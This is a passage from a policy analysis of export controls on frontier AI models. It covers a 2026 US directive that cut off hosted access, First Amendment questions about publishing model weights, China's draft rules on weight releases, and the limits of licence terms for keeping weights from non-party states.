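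The shutdown was broad partly because the letter defined outsiders by nationality. Nationality is hard to check online, and many people who build American models are foreigners. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories at up to 70%. A treaty could avoid much of this trouble by denying access to customers located in non-party states, regardless of their nationality. Some users would disguise their location, but the provider would not have to lock out its own engineers.

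### Is hosted access an export?

The letter had two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the EAR also lets BIS require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown finds several difficulties with the letter. BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives neither the source code nor the underlying technology. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026. The regulations also define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name that item. A legal ground tied to particular countries is also an awkward basis for a worldwide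 requirement. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and National Security Council, likewise called the controls unprecedented.

Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not give BIS this power. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

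The department's argument is stronger if its claim is narrower. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have been concerned with what these particular models could produce, without claiming authority over AI models in general. When a hosted model writes a working attack for a user abroad, the attack crosses the border even though the weights do not. On this theory, the department could restrict a few models with known offensive abilities without restricting ordinary cloud software.

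An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The suit was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls. Treaty drafters could settle the question in their text by stating whether "supply" includes hosted access.

### The open models of that week

On 13 June, the day after the letter, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it, and promoted it as available without borders. The next day the city of Rio de Janeiro released its Qwen-based model. The Japanese laboratory Sakana soon advertised a model, Fugu Ultra, as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to the directive.

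They are probably right about the marketing, and Sakana's slogan is strong evidence for it. The directive may have affected when and how these developers announced their models, but it didn't cause them to build the models, since one like GLM-5.2 takes a long time to train. GLM-5.2 also didn't replace what customers had lost, because it was months behind the closed models on cyber tasks.

The episode still shows how denying access to a model can help its competitors. Customers saw one government switch off a service within hours, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that those customers had no contractual remedy. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, published a post recommending open-weight models to customers who want control over their own systems. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, customers could have kept running the model,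 and the letter would have come too late to stop them. BIS can send such letters only about items subject to the EAR, which does not cover published weights.

The department has since relied more on pressure than on published rules. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the threat of export controls backs the review. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that no published standard links government test findings to particular restrictions. The administration's framework was still not public in October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said it was unclear which models the framework covered.

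### Could Commerce close the exclusion?

Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For a limit on releases, the chokepoint is the period before the upload, when the weights are still an unpublished file on the developer's computers and the exclusion for published material does not cover them.

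The department could therefore add an exception to section 734.7 to keep the weights of certain models subject to the EAR even after publication. In 2020 it added one for computer files that let a machine tool or 3D printer make a gun, so those files stay controlled even when someone posts them online. Some encryption software also stays controlled after publication. According to a note in the regulations, which BIS reprinted in the Diffusion rule, encryption software is controlled for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it conveys, and the department could apply the same reasoning to weights.

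The Montreal Protocol's wording leaves open whether publishing something to the world counts as an export. Under the United States encryption rules, making controlled encryption software available on a website is an export unless the owner takes adequate precautions against downloads from abroad. A similar clause for weights would require a developer to get a licence or block foreign downloads.

BIS might also send a letter to one developer shortly before a release. That would be quicker than a new rule, but the department would have to defend the view that posting weights is an export without a regulation that defines it as one. Congress could provide a firmer legal basis by passing the ENFORCE Act, which would let BIS control exports of covered AI systems, according to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*.

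All of these measures would restrict Americans too. An article on the legal website Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check users' identities, and would do little about misuse inside the country. The first objection is hard to answer because a public download page cannot serve only people in the United States, so an export rule would in practice restrict publication itself. The second matters less for a treaty meant to withhold models from non-parties, though voters might reasonably ask why they should lose access to achieve that.

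The exception would also come too late for anything already public, and other countries would still have their own rules, including those that China is drafting. But the exclusion is the department's own regulation, so the department could fairly easily draft a change removing it for the most capable models, though defending that change in court would be harder.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing systems that stop people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful. If publishing weights is speech, requiring a licence first looks very much like a prior restraint. A treaty would not remove the problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights.

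Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine, whereas people use source code, the text programmers write, to express ideas to each other. A programmer can learn a method by reading a page of source code, but nobody could learn much by reading Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2.8 billion pages if printed at a thousand to a page.

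Mark and Scher (2025) similarly conclude in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still discuss limits on open release as a possible prior restraint, so they leave the question open.

An article in Lawfare takes the opposing view, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. The article concedes that the point is contestable and leaves room for regulation, provided that lawmakers are precise about what they regulate.

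Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, defends the outputs of AI systems on two other grounds, that Americans have a right to receive information regardless of its source and that AI firms make protected editorial choices when they select training data and shape a model's behaviour. Barthold is writing about outputs, but a publisher of weights could similarly argue that a ban on publication would deprive Americans of the model's answers and that the weights embody the firm's choices. The argument about access to answers is weaker if hosted access remains available, since people could still get the answers that way.

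Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's opinion is hard to call a message from one person to another, because its user and everyone at the company might reject it. But the article does not claim that weights and outputs fall wholly outside the First Amendment.

Rozenshtein's distinction seems sound for most downloads, because most people want weights in order to run them. It fits researchers less well, because those who study how a model works inside do examine the weights, and BIS cited safety research as a reason to leave publication unrestricted. A court could accept that publishing weights is sometimes expressive and still uphold a limit aimed at what the weights can do. Courts came close to that position in the encryption cases of the 1990s.

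### Bernstein and Junger

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and discuss it with other researchers. The State Department told him he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995, and a district court held the next year that source code is speech. Control over such software then passed to the Commerce Department, which kept the licence requirement.

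In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on that expression. The rules gave officials wide discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision once an application had gone to the president, and offered applicants no meaningful review in court.

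Bernstein's victory before the Ninth Circuit panel covered only source code. The panel expressed no view on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs, and said that much software is surely not expressive. Later in 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before that rehearing took place, and the larger group never ruled. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

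Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such a program without a licence, but not the same chapter in electronic form. A district court ruled for the government in 1998. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

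Because the export rules had just changed, the Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether they were unconstitutional. It also said that judges should consider what code does as well as what it expresses, and pointed to intermediate scrutiny, an easier test for the government. Under that test, a rule must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

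No court in either case considered anything like model weights. *Junger* gives publishers some protection if judges compare weights to source code, at least in the four states of the Sixth Circuit, but the two cases offer little help if judges compare them to object code. Weights seem closer to object code, since a computer runs them and people can't read them, though researchers' use of published weights offers some support for the comparison to source code.

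Bernstein had been in court for nearly five years when the government eased its rules, and neither court had given a final answer by then. A similar challenge to a limit on releasing weights might leave that limit in doubt for several generations of models.

### Licensing with speech protections

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should contain First Amendment protections even before courts settle whether weights are speech. The system would then have a better chance of surviving if courts decide that they are, and the government would lose little except some discretion if courts decide that they are not.

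The Supreme Court described one set of such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed time. If the board wanted to ban a film, it had to go to court itself and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. The *Bernstein* panel applied these requirements to the encryption rules. The Supreme Court has since applied looser requirements to permit systems that don't consider what people say, and a threshold based on training compute might qualify for them.

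A licensing office could publish a list of the abilities that would lead it to refuse a license for weights, test each model for them and answer within, say, 30 days. The June directive met none of these conditions. The department had announced no standard beforehand, and Anthropic had no date by which to expect an answer. A similar letter against a planned publication would be much easier to challenge than a refusal under a published test.

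A prompt court ruling would be the hardest requirement to meet. A cinema can stop showing a film if the board wins, but nobody can recall published weights, so the developer would have to withhold them until the case ended. If that took a year, and open-weight models elsewhere were four to seven months behind the frontier, a foreign laboratory might publish an equally capable model before the court ruled. The developer could then argue that the refusal no longer protected anyone.

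## How do China's draft export rules treat open releases?

If American firms stopped publishing weights, the best model left for outsiders would probably be Chinese, and China's government is drafting export rules that cover releases of model weights. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. It proposes export controls on 40 technologies, including the most advanced AI models, and orders firms to register exports of those technologies until the controls take effect. Under the proposal, a Chinese developer would need a licence to publish such a model's weights, but the Ministry of Commerce promises to grant it almost automatically.

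### The proposal and the duty already in force

The two ministries keep a catalogue of controlled technology exports and have revised it several times since 2001. The version translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) has two parts. Prohibited technologies may not leave China under any circumstances, and restricted ones, a much longer list, need a licence. The contents change with China's industrial strengths. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, the July 2025 revision dropped controls on traditional architectural techniques and added controls on some battery-making technologies.

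The October draft would add 40 technologies, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. AI accounts for 23, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December, so the licences and tests for models are still proposals.

The duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. A firm must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes into foreign ownership or control. The duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. Firms must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement does not require them to wait for approval after registering.

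Exporters must enter the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the export on the registration form. A developer posting weights for the whole world has no one recipient or destination to enter, the same difficulty that the Montreal Protocol's wording would create for a treaty. The announcement does not list open release among the cases that require registration, but an open-source licence does license Chinese technology for use abroad. At least two firms seem to have read the requirement as covering open releases. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天, 2026), in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, so it has good access to officials and an interest in showing that the system works smoothly.

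### Which models the draft restricts

Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine South Reviews, sets out the draft's tests for large models. The core technology of a model counts as restricted if

C ≥ 10^26, or P ≥ 2 × 10^12, or R ≤ 10,

where C is its training compute in arithmetic operations, P is its number of parameters (weights) and R is its rank in the world by ability. Meeting any one test is enough.

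The first figure is the same as the American threshold of January 2025, and on its own it might cover few Chinese models. Training Kimi K3 may have taken only about a tenth of that compute. K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 fall under the draft because each has more than 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Rong ranks it in the world's top ten.

A developer could avoid the size test by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights, but the rank test would still restrict that model if it performed well enough. The rank test also adjusts as the field improves, because a model leaves the top ten as soon as enough better ones appear. However, a model's position depends on which ranking officials use. In July, K3 came first on a leaderboard for designing web pages, while the British and American assessors found it well behind the best closed models at cyber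 attacks. Officials who wanted to restrict or spare a particular model might find a ranking that supported them.

Other tests in the draft depend on a model's training data instead of its ability. Firms could not export models trained on what China classes as "core data", and would need a licence to export those trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. Yuyuan Tantian notes that these tests apply to models of any size.

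The draft also restricts agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. One test covers technology that coordinates at least 60 agents at once, and another covers agents that can choose among 200 or more outside tools. Both tests also include minimum accuracy scores. The draft would prohibit exports of high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

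Two further groups of controls affect whether outsiders could run the models they download. The draft restricts designs for many advanced chips and the technology for linking more than 10,000 of them in a cluster. It doesn't control finished products, so a non-party could still buy Huawei's chips if Huawei had enough to export. But Rong expects that a Chinese firm would need a licence to sell a complete data centre of that size to a customer in the Middle East or Southeast Asia.

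### What counts as an export

The ministry's spokesperson, answering reporters on the day of the announcement, said that the deciding question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Applied to a restricted model, this gives the following results:

| What the Chinese firm does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers hosted access through an API, app or website | Not a technology export |
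| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not a technology export |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's machines | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the rules |

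The Chinese draft does not cover hosted access, which the American directive of June 2026 did. The draft is strictest about private transfers, in which the developer gives the weights to a chosen recipient. A firm would need an ordinary licence to install an unpublished model at one bank in Jakarta, but could expect immediate permission to release the same model openly. American law similarly treats private transfers more strictly than open releases.

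This order is backwards for a treaty meant to withhold models, because publication leaves the supplier with the least control. The order makes more sense if the main worry is that foreign companies will acquire Chinese technology and keep it for themselves.

Rong traces the draft partly to the attempted sale of Manus, a firm that developed a popular AI agent in China. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. China's planning agency blocked the sale the following April, and in August Manus said it would stay independent. The draft's duty to register changes of ownership would clearly cover a similar sale. Publishing a model differs from such a sale because it gives no single foreign company an advantage.

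### What an automatic licence gives the state

The spokesperson described automatic licensing for open releases as "basically" 即报即出, which means roughly "export as soon as you report". This might amount to little more than an extra form for the developer, but the state gets more out of it.

Officials would learn of a release before it happened, which matters because they can do nothing about weights that are already public. The licence would also give them a legal way to intervene. A firm that published a restricted model without applying would have made an unlicensed export, even if the ministry had approved every earlier application on the day it was filed. The ministry could also stop granting licences automatically. It could require an ordinary licence for models with a certain ability, move a technology to the prohibited list, or take longer over one application.

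The ministry has said that it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops. Its spokesperson mentioned only removing outdated items, but the same procedure allows the ministry to tighten the rules. American officials would have to rewrite their exclusion for published material before they could restrict open releases.

The wording of the cyber controls also gives Chinese officials discretion over which models to cover. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code and restrict technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. General-purpose models can now do some of both. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported the proposal alongside the release of GLM-5.3, the model that wrote the Firefox attacks. If the ministry applied the prohibition to any model that can generate malicious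 code, an automatic licence would presumably not help, because prohibited technologies do not get licences. If it applied the prohibition only to specialised hacking tools, most open-weight models would be unaffected.

The licence can stop only a first publication. After that, the ministry could punish the developer but not recover the files. If a Chinese firm trains a model in another country, it is less clear that anything has left China.

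### Why Beijing has favoured open models

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's government could already have stopped a release without the catalogue, by legal or other means, so officials must have judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. The benefits to China help explain that judgement.

Several of the advantages China gets from open releases come from its shortage of computing power. Cheung and Wang cite figures showing that America's four biggest technology firms invested $350 billion or more in AI during 2025, while their Chinese rivals combined invested less than $40 billion. Developers elsewhere can use their own chips to improve a published Chinese model. Publication also lets Chinese chipmakers tune their products to the model, which makes it easier for its users to do without Nvidia. A firm with too few chips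 to serve users worldwide can still get them to adopt its model if they run it themselves.

Another benefit of open releases is influence abroad. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". Webster adds that foreign users of Qwen might give more business to Chinese cloud companies, and that capable free models undercut American firms' prices.

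Open weights also suit the Chinese government as a user. A ministry or army with the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can switch it off. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country but leave the state dependent on the company that made it.

The companies' own motives do not always favour openness. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that the firm kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed its mind after seeing how famous DeepSeek's R1 became. Li added that many Americans would not accept an API from a Chinese company, so Zhipu had to publish its models to reach them. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max closed to sell access. As Chinese models improve, more firms may be able to charge for access, and the government would then have to work harder to keep them publishing.

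This support has come with concern about control from the start. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to stop releases, since identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online in China, and considers a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests a more likely reason.

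### From the July meetings to the October draft

Before the draft appeared, officials had discussed much stricter limits. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the options included barring public release. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that the curbs could also have applied to the companies' unreleased models.

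Later that month, two people involved in the talks said the ministry was considering a narrower measure, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. It would limit foreign users' downloads of weights but still let overseas customers use the models as a service. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* cautioned at the time that officials had decided nothing.

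Legal scholars had meanwhile proposed dividing models into tiers. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file information with regulators. Strategic and frontier technology would go through export controls and a security assessment before release. Core technology relevant to national security would in principle stay closed, or be opened only under strict limits and controls.

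Huang Li proposed a negative list based on what a model can do. Under it, developers could not publish a model's weights if people could use them to learn how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the condition about computer flaws would rule out most capable coding models, including several that Chinese firms have already published.

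The October draft has the same broad structure as Chen's scheme. Most AI technology could be exported freely, an upper tier would need a licence, and a small group would be prohibited. But the draft is much milder on the tier that needs a licence. Chen wanted a security assessment before a frontier release, while the ministry mentions none for open releases in its answers. The draft also drops the limit on foreign downloads, though the ministry could easily restore it. It already proposes to treat published weights as an export and hosted access as something else, so it would only have to replace the automatic licence for publication with an ordinary one.

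### A closing door, or openness preserved

Some foreign observers took the draft as a warning. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described it as China's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote of a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open-weight models, under the title *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*

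Yuyuan Tantian argues the opposite, that the rules preserve openness by drawing clear boundaries. It points out that the ministry spent more of its answers on what the controls exclude than what they cover. It also argues that testing a model costs far less than training one, so publication lets many more institutions check models for dangers.

The releases since October support Yuyuan Tantian's account of current policy. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement. Its files are as large as K3's, so the model is almost certainly over the limit of 2 trillion weights, and it became the best open-weight model in the world by Raschka's measure. The release is better evidence than the two registrations, because anyone can check that the weights are public. It is weaker evidence about next year, because the licences are not yet in force and firms that expect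 tighter rules have a reason to publish early.

In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke combines the two readings, arguing that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. That seems right. A state outside China that builds its services on Qwen can keep every version it has downloaded, but it would be unwise to rely on getting future ones.

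### Easier exports for members

The ministry's spokesperson also promised more convenience and support for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when those exports serve training and capacity building, technology sharing or the joint writing of rules. The Shanghai-based organization, which 29 states signed up to as founding members in July 2026, is meant to help developing countries catch up in AI.

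The preference for members resembles a treaty that supplies its parties on better terms than outsiders. It sorts countries into groups, as American rules do, although Yuyuan Tantian contrasts those rules with China's "non-discriminatory" standards. Non-members can still use hosted Chinese models, download published ones and apply for licences to receive the rest. The ministry has not said how much easier exports to members will be, and it did not make the preference conditional on members restricting their own AI firms.

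While Chinese developers keep publishing their best models, the preference for members can add little to their access, because everyone else can download the same files. It matters more for closed models such as ERNIE 5.0, and for help with chips and data centres. As an invented example, suppose the best published model is worth 70 to a state, and members can also get a closed Chinese model worth 75. Membership then adds 5. If Beijing stopped open releases, and the older Chinese models eventually fell behind one published elsewhere that was worth only 50, membership would add 25. Ending the automatic licences would therefore make the organisation more attractive to join, even if China offered its members nothing new.

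## Can licence terms keep published weights from outsiders?

In September 2025 the Chinese company Tencent published the weights of the image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0. The licence did not cover the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and Tencent (2025) called any use of the model there "unlicensed and unauthorized". A developer in a country that has joined the treaty could copy that clause and list the non-parties instead. The weights could then stay on a public site for everyone else, without any change in export law.

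A model licence sets the terms on which a developer lets others use its weights. Those terms don't stop people in London or Seoul from copying published files. They give the developer only a possible legal claim against anyone who ignores them, and that claim has little value unless the developer can find those people, sue them and collect damages.

### What the licences forbid

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets people use, alter and share the weights for free if they obey the law, including trade rules, and follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. The policy bans use for warfare, espionage, the nuclear industry and other military purposes. It also gives people and companies based in the EU no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which take in images as well as text.

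Google wrote its own licence terms for Gemma models up to Gemma 3, and Moonshot AI did the same for Kimi K3. Many Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek releases instead use MIT or Apache 2.0, standard open-source licences that allow almost any use.

| Licence | Military use | Excluded places | Trade law | What users must pass on | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Banned | EU, for multimodal models | Named | The whole licence | California |
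| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | Banned | EU, UK, South Korea | Named | The licence, with its use limits as enforceable terms | Hong Kong |
| Gemma, up to Gemma 3 | No specific ban | None | Covered by a general duty to obey the law | The use limits, as enforceable terms | California |
| Kimi K3 | No specific ban | None | Covered by a general duty to obey the law | Copyright and permission notice | None named |
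| MIT and Apache 2.0 | No ban | None | Not mentioned | The licence text and notices | None named |

Tencent's terms go furthest. They treat a model distilled from Hunyuan as a derivative, so the territorial exclusions apply to that model too. They also forbid users to display Hunyuan's outputs in the excluded territories, although Tencent claims no rights in the outputs. Tencent would probably have no claim against a London newspaper that printed a Hunyuan picture without accepting the licence.

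Meta's EU exclusion is much narrower than it looks. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may let developers in its EU office work with the multimodal models, and may sell products containing them to EU customers. If a treaty clause had the same exceptions, a contractor in a party state could sell a product containing the weights to a ministry in a non-party state. Tencent's clause avoids this problem because it depends on where people use the model.

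Meta had no reason to close the gap that let Europeans use its multimodal models through other companies' products. When it withheld the models from Europe in 2024, it blamed unpredictable regulation there, so it was limiting its own legal exposure. A treaty would aim to keep non-parties from using the technology, including through such products.

### Developers have been dropping the strict terms

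Tencent has since dropped the territorial clause for its main language models. It released Hy3 under Apache 2.0 in 2026 and named a company in South Korea, one of the places it used to exclude, among the partners offering the model. In the Hugging Face post *Thank you for the model and the license change!*, ilintar, a user in the EU, thanked the company for listening to feedback. The larger Hy4 followed in November under the same licence, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

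Other developers have also moved to more permissive licences. DeepSeek's licence of October 2023, which covered the first release of its V3 model, banned military use and required users to impose the same ban on anyone they passed the model to, but DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025. Google switched to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4. Meta used Apache 2.0 for a small model with 30 billion weights, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

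Moonshot AI has made its licence stricter, but only for commercial use. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) compares the licences for Kimi K2 and K3. The K2 licence required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The K3 licence keeps that rule and adds another for companies that sell access to language models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before it can use K3 commercially.

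Neither condition applies to internal use, which the K3 licence defines as any use that does not make the model, its outputs or its abilities available to third parties. An intelligence service that ran K3 on its own computers and kept the results to itself would be using it internally. It would owe Moonshot AI nothing and would not need to tell the company about its use.

Competition probably explains much of the movement towards permissive terms. A company choosing between two similar models has good reason to take the one whose licence its lawyers can approve faster. If a treaty required restrictive clauses, developers in party states would compete with each other on equal terms, but they would lose users to developers in non-party states.

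A new clause would also not apply to old releases. Apache 2.0 grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence, so Tencent could not add a list of non-parties to the licence for copies of Hy4 that people already have. Llama's licence is slightly more adaptable because it requires users to obey trade law as it stands at the time. If a party banned supply to non-parties, such supply would automatically breach the Llama licence. Meta could then end the offender's rights and demand that it delete the files.

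### Who could sue, and on what ground

Only the licensor can normally sue for breach of a licence. For Llama 4, the licensor is Meta's Irish company if the user is in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and the American parent company otherwise. A government that had signed the treaty could not sue under the licence unless it passed a law allowing it to.

Meta or Tencent could sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement, or both. A contract claim requires an agreement, which someone who clicks "I Accept" has clearly made. Both licences are also written to bind anyone who simply uses the files, but American courts have been reluctant to enforce terms against people who had no fair notice of them.

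The contract also does not automatically bind people who later obtain the file. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that the buyer of a telephone directory on CD-ROM was bound by the licence in the box, but added that the licence would not affect a stranger who found a copy in the street. Suppose a firm in a party state accepts a territorial clause, then gives the weights to a university in a non-party state, which removes the licence file and posts the weights online. The developer has a good contract claim against the firm. It has a weaker claim against the university, which may have seen the terms, and probably none against the thousands of people who download the weights from the university.

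Copyright could fill this gap, since it binds people who never agreed to the licence. But it protects only original works, and courts have not settled whether weights qualify. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused to protect an alphabetical telephone directory because compiling it took labour but no creativity. The hundreds of millions of dollars a developer spends on training therefore do not help show that its weights are original. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work must have a human author, and no human chooses any of the trillions of numbers in Kimi K3.

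A developer could reply, as it might in a free-speech case, that the weights express its staff's creative choices. It could also point out that copyright protects object code, but that comparison is weak because object code is translated from source code that a person wrote, and weights are not. Meta and Tencent avoid the question in their licences by licensing their "intellectual property or other rights" in the model, whatever those turn out to be.

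EU law has a separate 15-year right for databases, based on investment rather than creativity. It would not help Meta's American parent or Tencent much, because it protects only makers with a base in the EU. The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2004 that money spent on creating data, as opposed to collecting it, does not count towards the required investment.

Even if weights have copyright, whether copyright can enforce a licence clause depends on what the clause restricts. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. But in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that players who used forbidden bots in an online game broke their contract without infringing copyright, because the rule against bots had nothing to do with copying or distribution. A ban on sending weights to non-parties concerns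 distribution, so copyright could support it. A ban on military use looks more like the rule against bots, and if courts treated it that way, it would bind only those who had agreed to it.

If weights have no copyright, courts are more likely to refuse to enforce the ban on distribution. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that the lyrics website Genius could not use its terms of service to stop Google from copying lyrics, because only copyright law could govern such copying. A defendant sued over a territorial clause would certainly make the same argument, though other courts, including the one in *ProCD*, have been more willing to enforce contracts of this kind.

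A developer that won in court would still have to prove a loss. Because it gave the weights away, it could not claim the price of a sale. It would also be hard to check whether anyone had obeyed an order to delete the files. Meta states that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a Llama model once people have downloaded it. Its policy gives an email address for reporting violations, so the company depends largely on other people to notice them.

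### Gates, location blocks and mirrors

Besides attaching terms to a file, a developer can gate the download, requiring people to identify themselves and accept the licence first. For many Llama models on Hugging Face, Meta asks for a name, date of birth, country and employer. Gating makes the contract easier to prove and lets the developer refuse someone who truthfully gives their country as North Korea.

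People can avoid Meta's form, however, because the Llama licence lets every licensee pass the weights on. Unsloth, the company that compresses Kimi models, has long offered copies of Llama models for download without the form. These copies are legal as long as they include the licence. Redistribution is even easier under Apache 2.0, and one user has posted a copy of all 99 weight files of Tencent's *Hy3*.

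Access checks could keep out non-parties only if the licence forbade redistribution and every official source applied the same checks. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) lists Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the four places to get that model. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it easily the strongest American open-weight model at the time, so a single careless distributor would have mattered.

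Location blocks reject download requests from internet addresses in certain countries. People get around them by using a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from elsewhere, or by asking a friend abroad for a copy. China's experience suggests that a block achieves little once copies exist. Hugging Face has been inaccessible from the mainland since 2023, but developers there get the same models from mirror sites and from Alibaba's ModelScope. The Chinese government has tolerated the mirrors, and a non-party's government would have good reason to run one.

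Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* similarly objects that outsiders would use intermediaries to get around legal controls on open models, as they have with chips. The objection is stronger for weights, because an intermediary needs to download a model only once.

### Llama and the Chinese military

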